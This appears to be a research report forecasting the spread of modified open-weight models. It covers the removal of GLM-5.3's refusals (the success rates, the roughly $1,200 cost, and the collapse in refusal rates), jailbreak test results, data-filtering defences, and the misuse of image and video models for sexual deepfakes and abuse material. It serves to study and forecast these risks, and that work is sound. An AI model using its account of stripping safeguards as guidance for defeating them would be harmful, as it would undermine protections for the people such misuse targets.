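Producers also differ in which parent models they choose. The producer with 192 originals takes 61% of its parents from Chinese families, while two other leading producers use Western models 83% and 69% of the time. 10a Labs concludes that people choose Qwen because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese. A forecast of the share of safety-stripped versions with Chinese parents should start near 50%, not 70%.

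The number of versions also depends on the model's size. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the census. A very capable model that needs a data centre will probably have fewer versions without safety training than a mediocre small one, even though each of its versions may be more dangerous.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the best-documented case of a large model. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Interconnects' index lists them a week later, on 4 September, so delays counted from that date will be a week too short.

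A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's models with their safeguards on. Some of the techniques require access to the weights or to parts of the system that a company can close off, so the difference in results mostly reflects open versus closed release, not how carefully each company trained its model to refuse.

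*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that, in the study, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and 2% to 12% afterwards. Its score on science questions did not fall. The work cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing time, and the company estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Only one person has to pay that, because everyone else can download the modified model.

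GLM-5.3 wrote a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56, a difference well within chance. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview scored 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a less alarming conclusion. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the best American models. On one test GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American model 44.4%. This assessment is compatible with Anthropic's because the two used different methods. Vonk explains that CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted complete attacks. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American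 models, which by then were newer than Mythos Preview.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides a more general estimate. AISI found that two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. When a closed model first shows some hacking ability, a forecaster can therefore assume that a comparable open-weight model is likely to follow in four to seven months. GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

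The safety-stripped version then takes very little extra time. Modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, and the 17 October DeepSeek model on Hugging Face's trending list had one after about a day. These two cases drew attention partly because they were fast, so they don't give a fair base rate. Comparing the publication dates in the census with the parent models' release dates would produce a base rate covering hundreds of models.

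Few people can run GLM-5.3 at home. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, and Vonk notes that the model needs data-centre hardware. Renting that hardware is easy enough for a criminal group but an obstacle for a casual user.

### Legitimate uses and the lack of known attacks

商傳媒's *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article, reports that the developer of the program behind the November jump says most demand for safety-stripped models comes from legitimate research. The developer has an interest in saying so and cites no survey. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who criticises the free distribution of these models, agrees that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

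The census is only weak evidence for either side. Three-quarters of its applications are ambiguous, so they can't be assumed to be legitimate, and the largest category, at 37%, is general chatbots. The census also doesn't measure what people do with the applications. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, would like a compromise that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

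There is little evidence of harm so far. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, which Lambert takes as a point against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate and visible disaster. But only 39 days had passed since the release, investigators often need longer than that to trace an attack, and a model running on the attacker's own machine leaves no records with its developer. A forecaster should therefore lower the probability of a publicly attributed attack in the first month more than the probability of misuse in the first year.

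### Refusals and skill

Removing refusals doesn't teach a model new skills. GLM-5.3 learned to exploit software flaws during Z.ai's training, and the version without refusals only makes that skill easier to use. A small model that can't write a working attack still won't be able to after someone removes its refusals.

This argument is correct but limited, because access to a skill matters as much to a user as whether the model has it. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, removing refusals and adding web search accounted for most of the improvement in biology. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing there. The effect of removing refusals therefore depends on how often the original model refuses the task, which a forecaster can test in an afternoon.

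Many models labeled "uncensored" still refuse some unsafe requests. A 2025 study that 10a Labs cites found that such models complied with 74.1% of them.

### Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals can't reveal dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one version on all the data. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered model did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, with no measurable loss of general ability.

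They then tried to teach the filtered model the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and it still resisted. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text also left the filtered model without the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the best earlier methods. This matters for derivatives because most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in its safeguards and may break them by accident.

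However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $70 at the $2 per chip-hour implied by Anthropic's GLM-5.3 figures. A determined group could spend a thousand times as much, and the study doesn't show what the result would be.

More precise filtering may work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. But the factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned during its original training, and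 fine-tuning it to recover the knowledge could take far less computing power than that factor suggests.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) directly measured how much medical text a model needs to recover. They filtered the data and also trained the model to be worse at medical text while it learned everything else. A model with 1 billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

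All three studies used fairly small models and tested biology or medicine. Nobody has shown that filtering works as well for hacking, where much of the useful knowledge is ordinary programming that a developer wants the model to have. Filtering may not work as well for models of proteins and genomes either, which *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes as an open question. *Position* (2026) warns that the same methods also allow a government or company to suppress information it dislikes.

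Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers, and the models used them well. An additional safeguard blocked this, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They note that someone who can search for dangerous information may not need a model's help. This is less likely to hold when the answer is scattered across hundreds of papers.

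A forecaster judging a new release should ask whether the developer filtered the training data, for which subjects, and whether outsiders have tried to reverse the filtering. If the data was filtered and attempts to reverse it have failed, the forecaster has reason to expect the model's safety-stripped versions to be less capable on those subjects. Filtering reduces the overall risk much less if an equally capable unfiltered model is already available, because people who want the knowledge will start from that one.

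## Forecasting sexual deepfakes from earlier image models

Image generators have the longest record of misuse through derivatives, so they offer the clearest test of whether one generation of models predicts the next. Researchers have counted what people built on Stable Diffusion from 2022 and on Flux from 2024, and in late 2025 another group checked whether open video models were following the same pattern. The image record was a good guide to how heavily people would use the most popular open video model for sexual content, but a worse guide to how they would make it and whom they would target.

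### From Stable Diffusion to Flux

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, announced in April 2022, could already produce convincing photographs. OpenAI removed explicit images from its training data, blocked some requests and kept the weights private. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

Stable Diffusion came out four months later with public weights. Stability AI had trained it on web images that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. The company also supplied a licence, a user agreement and a filter that checked generated images, but people running the model on their own computers could ignore the licence and agreement and switch off the filter. Early misuse mostly involved celebrities. Within weeks, personalisation made it possible to target anyone with a few pictures online, and people began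 sharing the results as adapters.

To count these adapters, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". The 34,439 models were posted between November 2022 and December 2024 and had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 each. Four-fifths were LoRAs. Half of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded them had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975.

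The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. They dropped copies and little-used models, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. Of these, 2,083 depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. The share depicting real people was 29% for Flux models and 7% for Stable Diffusion models. This comparison is rough because an uploader who names an adapter after an actress may not mention the parent model.

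The number of new "Celebrity" models per month jumped in August 2024, when Flux was released, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44.3% of Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the increase to Flux's better pictures and cheaper customisation. The timing is consistent with this, but they don't break down the monthly "Celebrity" totals by parent model, so the rise may include adapters for older models too.

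*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* uses a different label, Civitai's own "person of interest" flag, and finds 33,804 adapters of real people, about 15% of all adapters on the site. This total differs from the count above by only 2%, so the scale is fairly certain. Removing fictional characters and groups left 16,078 named individuals.

The same study tracked 40 million images posted to Civitai. The share rated above the mildest of five content levels rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That 80% includes some non-sexual images, because the second level covers revealing clothing and violence.

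It also tested how derivatives differed from their parent models. The researchers gave the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The models mostly drew women nude and men in professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the parents of most of the ten, showed a weaker version of the same bias. Some of the ten were made for adult content, so the result is better evidence of what people choose to download than of what fine-tuning does by itself.

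Neither count measures how many sexual deepfakes people made, because an adapter used once for a harmless picture counts the same as one used for a thousand abusive pictures. Civitai also prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. Only 77 of the 34,439 models had the tag "nude", but 4,998 had "sexy".

### Paid requests

Requests are better evidence of what people want. Civitai ran a feature called Bounties, where users offered small payments for work they couldn't do themselves. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Of all requests, 62% were for a LoRA, which the buyer can reuse indefinitely. Adult content accounted for 48% of requests, and these paid an average of $6.

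Of the 323 requests for real people, 289 were for women and only 24 were openly sexual. That low count is a poor measure of how buyers used the adapters, because the rules banned openly sexual requests and a buyer could make sexual images at home with an adapter that looked innocent on the site.

In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people, nine months before it extended the ban to models. Ghosh and colleagues found that requests continued after the ban, and some were still on the site when they wrote the study. Civitai also had a standard notice saying that requests involving real people could only be for non-sexual images. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but only 58% of the sexual ones, where it was most needed.

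### Testing the precedent on video

By 2025, open video models could do roughly what image models had done in 2022. Kamachee and colleagues identified ten open-weight model families, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. In November 2025, they searched for each family's name in six Reddit forums (three general and three adult), on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models.

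They then compared each family's share of sexual and other results. Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 15.79% of the hits in the general forums and 40.08% in the adult ones, an adult-to-general ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means that a family appears more in sexual content than would be expected from its ordinary popularity.

| Family | General Reddit forums | Adult Reddit forums | Ratio, Reddit | Ratio, models on Civitai and archive | Ratio, videos on Civitai |
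|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.79% | 40.08% | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 23.95% | 45.51% | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.66% | 6.04% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 10.10% | 4.68% | 0.46 | no data | no data |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 7.71% | 2.34% | 0.30 | 0.71 | no data |
| CogVideoX | 7.87% | 0.60% | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Mochi 1 | 4.37% | 0.23% | 0.05 | 0.05 | no data |
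| LTX-Video | 10.88% | 0.45% | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| Cosmos | 6.02% | 0.08% | 0.01 | 0.83 | no data |
| SeedVR2 | 4.66% | 0.00% | 0.00 | 0.82 | no data |

Wan is the only family above 1 on all three measures, and Mochi 1, from the American company Genmo, is the only one with ratios of 0.05 or lower on both measures available for it. The results for the other families are less clear. LTX-Video is under-represented on Reddit but is the most over-represented family among models on Civitai and the archive. Kamachee and colleagues name it among the four families that people disproportionately use for sexual content, but two of its three ratios are below 1.

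These figures rest on several proxies. The researchers avoided searching for abusive material, for legal and ethical reasons, and assumed that a model's overall use for sexual content tracks its use for NCII. But sexual content also includes depictions of fictional characters and consenting adults, and a search hit can be a complaint about a model rather than a video made with it.

Some search terms were also ambiguous. "Mochi" is also a Japanese rice cake and a common name for pets and cartoon characters. Mochi 1 has 13.6% of the non-sexual model hits on Civitai and the archive, third behind Wan and HunyuanVideo, which is surprisingly high given how little presence it has elsewhere. If many of those hits are unrelated to the model, its ratio of 0.05 there is too low.

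A ratio also depends on which models are compared. In the paper's separate comparison with a closed video generator from xAI, Wan's Reddit ratio is 1.39 instead of 2.54, and Stable Video Diffusion's is 1.04 instead of 1.90. Their order stays the same, so a forecaster would do better to use the study's ranking than its exact ratios.

### A check against actual abuse images

A few months later, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), researchers at a German security institute, did look at abusive material. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, they followed an anonymous forum for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, a third of them videos. They used commercial detection software to estimate which model had produced each file.

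Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos, so the proxy study's choice of model was right. HunyuanVideo was second with 7.3%, and Stable Video Diffusion, which had the largest share of hits in the adult Reddit forums, must have had less. The Reddit search probably overstated Stable Video Diffusion's current use because the model is older and had more time to accumulate posts. The detection software can identify only the models it covers, and it may attribute a new model's output to an older one.

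About eighteen months after Flux came out, it accounted for 15.3% of wholly generated images, and the Stable Diffusion family for 42.4%. In this use, a better model seems to add to the older ones without quickly replacing them. A forecast that assumes everyone will move to the newest release will be wrong for images, though it can be nearly right for video, as with Wan.

The study also found that 55.8% of the targets, and 60.3% of those in videos, were not celebrities. Counts of adapters could not have predicted this change. Nearly all the adapters of real people that forum members shared for sexual use were of female celebrities, because training an adapter takes several good photographs. Newer tools can edit or animate a single photograph, so making a deepfake of a classmate or colleague no longer requires training an adapter.

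Cui and colleagues contrast the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research. This overstates the change over time, because the earlier figure comes from a site that allowed only celebrities as targets, and the forum had no such rule. Their own data supports their explanation better. SDXL, the base model for many celebrity adapters, produced 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. For video, where one photograph is enough, Wan produced the largest share in both groups.

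### Training data, quality or popularity

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers' choices shape misuse, and they discuss training data most. But the comparison between Wan and Mochi 1 shows that what a developer says about filtering that data is a poor predictor on its own. Alibaba's technical report briefly mentions filtering sexual content from Wan's training data, while Genmo reported no filtering for Mochi 1. Yet Wan dominates sexual video and Mochi 1 barely appears. Alibaba's filter may have been weak, as the company did not explain it when the researchers asked.

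Popularity is a better predictor. Ranking the ten families by their share of hits in the general Reddit forums gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their share in the adult ones (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match). On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others, so popularity among hobbyists alone would have identified the open video model most used for sexual content.

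But sexual use is more concentrated than popularity alone would explain. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together had 40% of the hits in the general forums and 86% in the adult ones. People making sexual content seem to use fewer models, presumably those that do it best. Wan came in several sizes, including one that fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and some versions could animate a photograph. Mochi 1 launched as a larger model that accepted only text. Those differences would make Wan more useful for deepfakes regardless of its training data, though no study has separated their effects.

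Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the best available test of filtering. Stability AI released it in November 2022, only three months after the original, and trained it on data from which a filter had removed adult images. Kamachee and colleagues later counted models tagged as sexual on Civitai:

| Version | Sexual models | Sexual models per other model | Other models (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
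| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Version 1.x has about 200 times as many sexual models as 2.x, but it also has about 81 times as many models of other kinds. Most of the gap in sexual models therefore exists because people built very little on 2.x, and the gap overstates the effect of filtering. The ratio of sexual to other models is about 2.5 times as high for 1.x, which accounts for the rest of the gap (81 × 2.5 ≈ 200).

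How much of the 200-fold difference the filter explains depends on why people avoided 2.x. If they avoided it only because it couldn't produce nudity, the filter explains all of the difference. Some users gave that reason, but others complained that 2.0 was bad at celebrities and artists' styles, which was partly due to its new text component. Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1 a month later, but the 2.x series still attracted few derivatives. The filter therefore reduced the number of sexual derivatives by a factor of between 2.5 and 200, and this record doesn't support a narrower estimate.

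Users who avoided 2.x could also use version 1.5 instead, which was free, ran on the same hardware and already had a growing stock of adapters. Filtering 2.x may therefore have greatly reduced misuse of that model with little effect on total misuse. Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023 without explaining how it had handled sexual images, and people resumed making sexual derivatives, at an even higher rate than with 1.x.

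The most useful pattern for forecasting is that Stable Diffusion 1.x, SDXL, Flux and Wan each became a leading choice for ordinary hobby work and then a leading source of sexual deepfakes. Adding two imaginary cases as before, one where the pattern holds and one where it fails, changes four out of four to a base rate of 5 out of 6, or 83%. The cases aren't independent, since many of the same people used the same sites each time. The estimate also applies only once a model has become popular, and most releases never do.

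### The derivatives of derivatives

The largest census of harmful image models shows why a search for a model's direct children would miss much of this. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for models advertised for purposes that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026 it had found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately, and three-quarters were for sexual content.

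The most common parent was Illustrious, with 7,917 models, followed by Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x combined, with 4,812, and Pony, with 4,779. Illustrious and Pony are themselves derivatives of SDXL that hobbyists treat as base models. Together they account for 57% of the models with a known parent. Both specialise in anime and cartoon styles, so this result mainly concerns drawn pornography and is less informative about deepfakes.

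Wang and colleagues also tested whether the derivatives do what their makers advertise. They compared 170 of them with 18 parent models on a set of harmful requests, and another AI model scored the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The parents averaged 3.07. The derivatives averaged 3.42 on their own subjects, or 3.49 with the special words their makers recommend. The gain is modest because the parents already produced much of the material. Testing a new image model before anyone modifies it is therefore more useful than doing the same for a language model that refuses most harmful requests.

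Only 935 models in the census depicted real people, against some 34,000 in the earlier studies. The gap doesn't show that 97% of them disappeared, because the census searched for a few keywords per category and many adapters of real people give only the person's name. The census also came a year after Civitai's ban.

### Civitai's ban and what followed

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. In May, following new laws and pressure from its payment processors, it banned all models made to reproduce a real person's likeness. Until then it had been by far the largest source of such models, and the news site 404 Media called the ban a major blow to people making non-consensual pornography.

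Users had begun saving copies before the May ban. Of the harmful models in the census dated April 2025, 62% were on a single archive site, and about four-fifths of those arrived on 24 April, the day after the first rule change. Wang and colleagues describe this as a mass migration by developers. But every model in the census from that site was a copy from elsewhere, so a single bulk import by the site's operators could also have caused the spike.

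Civitai gained 451 harmful models in April and 446 in May. These totals cover every kind of harmful model, including cartoon pornography that Civitai still allowed, so they don't show whether its ban on models of real people worked.

Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 banned models to Hugging Face, about 15% of the 33,804 that Civitai had hosted at the start of the year and a smaller share of the number it hosted by May. Hugging Face took nearly five months to remove some of them, despite repeated requests. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there whose file names indicated they were for making pornographic images of female celebrities, although the site's policy forbids sexual content made without consent.

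Two later studies give figures on the survival of removed models. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the models in their census had been banned at their original site but were still available. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the models on the platform used by the forum they studied had been deleted from their original site at least once and could still be downloaded. Both studies started from models that people could still find, so they missed any that had vanished completely, and neither figure is the chance that a banned model survives.

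The ban may still have done some good. Kamachee and colleagues argue that extra effort deters casual users even when determined ones get through, and they point out that many people who make deepfakes of classmates are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is sensible, but there is no equivalent figure for the ban because nobody has measured how many deepfakes people made before and after it.

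A forecaster should expect copies to appear on other sites within days of the next ban. It is much harder to determine whether fewer people use them.

### Editing tools on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, attention moved from adapters to tools that edit a photograph directly. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined the image-editing applications that Hugging Face hosts and lets people use in a browser. AI Forensics tested the models behind the applications ranked highest on 25 June, giving each a picture of a woman and a single plain request to undress her. To avoid harming anyone, it used an AI-generated picture of a woman who does not exist.

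*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that seven of the nine leading tools complied with a single test request. Only 3% of the audited applications showed any sign of checking their output. A tool that refuses one request may comply with a differently worded one, so the test was lenient.

AI Forensics also monitored people's requests and classed 73% as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, which is about 61% of all monitored requests. Women were the targets in 95% of cases. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. These shares may not hold for everyone who edits images on the site.

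A member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July to ask what review such applications went through before they became public. The question matters for forecasting because Hugging Face can switch off an application on its own servers, but not a model that people have downloaded.

These tools also make the number of adapters a less reliable warning sign. In 2023, the number of adapters for real people rose along with the ability to make deepfakes of them. An editing model that complies with a plain request needs no adapter, so its misuse could grow while the number of such adapters stays flat. Closed models can also be misused in this way. According to a report cited by Cui and colleagues, people used xAI's image generator to make about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 of children. xAI's own safeguards let the requests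 through, so users didn't need the model's weights.

### What the abuse statistics measure

Two organisations publish the most quoted figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but neither designed its figures to measure the effects of open models.

American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports involving generative AI rose about fourteenfold, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. They include images as well as AI-written guides to grooming and other forms of exploitation. One report can cover one file or many, and the total depends on how hard companies look.

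Counts of AI-related reports can badly mislead forecasters. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million such reports for 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it was collecting to train AI. The jump in reports therefore mostly reflected one company's screening of its training data and was not evidence of a surge in generated images.

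The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counts material that its analysts have found and confirmed. Its count of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, an increase of 26,362%. The percentage is so large because the 2024 count was tiny. The increase is real and fits the arrival of capable video models. But the count covers only what the analysts came across, so it doesn't measure how many videos exist, and another 264-fold increase would be a poor forecast for 2026.

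Neither organisation's totals show which model produced the material, and both leave out adult victims, who are the main targets in the adapter studies. The totals can confirm that a problem is growing, but not whether a forecast about a particular release was right. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) calls for safety work before a model's release and independent auditing before and after it. Audits that recorded which models can produce such material, and how much modification each one needs, would give forecasters the information about particular models that the current statistics lack.

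## Writing a forecast for a new release and checking old ones

A forecaster can settle most questions about a single release from Hugging Face's public records if they fix the counting rules in advance and save the lists on the right days. Suppose an established lab other than Alibaba publishes base and chat versions of a language model with 30 billion weights at noon UTC on 12 January 2027. The lab's earlier models have drawn thousands of derivatives. The new model has an Apache licence, and llama.cpp can run it on the first day. At 4 bits per weight it takes up a little over 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card.

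### Five questions with resolution rules

1. **Will a quantized copy appear within a day?** Yes if, by noon UTC on 13 January, an account outside the lab has uploaded a lower-precision copy to Hugging Face that loads and answers in a public program. The upload time of the weight files decides, because some people create the page in advance.
2. **How many derivatives will it have after 30 days?** The answer is the number of public repositories on 11 February that name either version as their direct parent. A repository counts once, however many files it holds.
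3. **Will a safety-stripped version appear within a week?** Yes if, by 19 January, an outside account has posted a derivative that complies with at least half of the requests that the original refuses in a published safety test.
4. **How many redistributions will each safety-stripped version have after 90 days?** On 12 April, divide the number of compressed copies from other accounts by the number of originals. The question is void if there are no originals.
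5. **Will it be a leading base after a year?** Yes if it is among the ten language models with the most new direct derivatives in the 90 days before 12 January 2028.

The third question needs a test because many models labelled "uncensored" still refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) evaluated selected modified models on unsafe prompts for the same reason.

### Turning base rates into answers

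For the first question, the best reference class is releases from well-known developers that llama.cpp could run at launch. In the timing table, four of these had a copy within about a day: Llama 2's smaller versions, Mistral 7B, gpt-oss and Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3 is a fifth, because ggml-org's *Qwen 3* collection lists converted files that the maintainers of llama.cpp last updated on 28 April 2025, the day Alibaba released the series. A few other releases may belong in the class, but the dates of their first copies are unknown.

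When all n past cases agree, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five out of five becomes 6/7, or 86%. Twenty out of twenty would give 95%, and reaching 97% would take 32 cases without a failure. Going above 86% from five cases therefore requires some knowledge of how people make these copies. Several groups now routinely convert notable releases, so a forecast of 97% is reasonable. The other 3% covers a botched launch or a download page that makes users wait for approval.

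The evidence for the second question is thinner, because no release in the timing table has a 30-day count. DeepSeek-R1's eight originals averaged about 100 derivatives each by day 13. At the second-week pace of about three a day, that average would have reached 150 by day 30, but few releases get R1's publicity. Granite 3.1 had only eighteen direct children months after its release. All of Alibaba's models together gain roughly 6,000 derivatives in 30 days, so 800 for one outside model would be a remarkable success. A median of 120 and an 80% range of 25 to 800 fit these cases. The closest precedent is Meta's Apache-licensed model from August 2026, which 凤凰网 identifies as Muse-Glimmer-30B. Looking up its 30-day count would probably narrow the range more than any calculation.

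The two dated cases for a safety-stripped version are GLM-5.3 and the DeepSeek model of 17 October, and both had one within days. The correction gives 3/4, or 75%. Those cases attracted attention partly because they were fast, which is a reason to go lower, but removing refusals has become much easier. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face with their refusals edited out, against about 600 in 2024. At 30 billion weights, the new model is also far smaller than the largest models, where the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point warns that removing refusals is uncertain and often damages performance. The account huginnfork already offers compressed copies of an uncensored model of similar size, Qwen3.6-27B. A forecast of 93% allows for a first attempt that fails the test.

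The 10a Labs census gives a base rate of 2.4 redistributions per original, or about 2.1 without the large redistributor that has since vanished. Ninety days is less time than most of the census models had to accumulate copies, but people are making compressed copies faster. According to news.baeke.info (2026), repositories in the GGUF format grew 464% in seven months, while those for the standard Transformers library grew 16%. The shorter time and faster copying roughly cancel out, so the median stays at 2, with a range of 0.7 to 5. The upper end is high because there are few originals, and one comes from the producer whose models average more than nine copies.

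For the last question, Qwen accounts for 69% of new derivatives, so it would probably hold about seven of the ten places. Older models, such as Llama 3.1, might hold half of the other three. If there are 30 serious new models for the remaining one and a half places, each has an average chance of 5%. An established lab's model should do better than average, but 30 billion weights is a disadvantage because most downloads go to smaller models, so the answer stays at 5%. For an Alibaba model of the same size, 15% would be a more sensible estimate.

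The next table shows how the answers would change if one feature of the release were different. The shifts are judgements, because nobody has measured these effects separately.

| Question | Forecast | 300 billion weights | llama.cpp can't run it | Non-commercial licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy in a day | 97% | 90% | 70% | 97% |
| Derivatives at 30 days | 120 (25–800) | 40 (8–250) | 70 (15–500) | 100 (20–700) |
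| Safety-stripped in a week | 93% | 80% | 85% | 92% |
| Redistributions per version | 2 (0.7–5) | 1.5 (0.4–4) | 1 (0.2–3) | 2 (0.7–5) |
| Top-ten base after a year | 5% | 1% | 4% | 4% |

The licence column barely moves because hobbyists often ignore licence terms. It would move more for a question about commercial products.

### Scoring with the Brier score

The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The expected score is best when p equals the true chance, so exaggerating confidence makes it worse.

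A range has to be split into yes-or-no questions before it can be scored. The range for derivatives implies a 90% chance of at least 25, a 50% chance of at least 120 and a 10% chance of more than 800. If the count is 210, the three scores are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.09. If the count is 15, the scores are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.36.

Suppose the quantized copy and the safety-stripped version both appear on time, the model has 210 derivatives and 1.4 redistributions per version, and it misses the top ten. The five scores are then 0.0009, 0.09, 0.0049, 0.09 and 0.0025, and their average is 0.038.

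That result looks excellent partly because three of the questions were easy. A fairer comparison is with someone who used the corrected base rates without adjusting them. On the first question, that person's forecast of 86% scores 0.02 if the copy appears and 0.73 if it doesn't, while the adjusted forecast of 97% scores 0.0009 or 0.94. Over many releases, the adjustment improves the average score only if copies appear within a day more than about 91% of the time. One release isn't enough to test that, so the forecaster should ask the same questions about every release that meets a fixed rule.

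### From a closed model's ability to one that people can modify

An official may want to forecast from an earlier starting point, when a closed model first shows a worrying ability and no open model has it. The time until many people can modify a model with that ability is then a sum:

lag to a comparable open model + delay to derivatives + delay to cheap hardware

Published estimates of the first term differ by several months. According to 凤凰网's summary, Reynolds's November survey for Hugging Face used a composite ranking called AI World and put leading open models 2 to 5 months behind closed models with similar scores. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026, up from three months for 2023 to October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated lags for single releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when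 its weights came out on 4 November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

Part of the disagreement is about when to measure the lag. An open model's lag is shortest on its release day and grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December. Epoch averages the lag over every day, including the long waits between releases.

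Raschka and Epoch also start counting the lag from different days. Suppose one closed model reaches a score on day 0, a better closed model arrives on day 60, and an open model matches the first on day 100. Raschka counts from the first day a closed model reached the score, so the lag is 100 days. Epoch counts from the last day the closed leader was not significantly better than the open model, so the lag is about 40 days.

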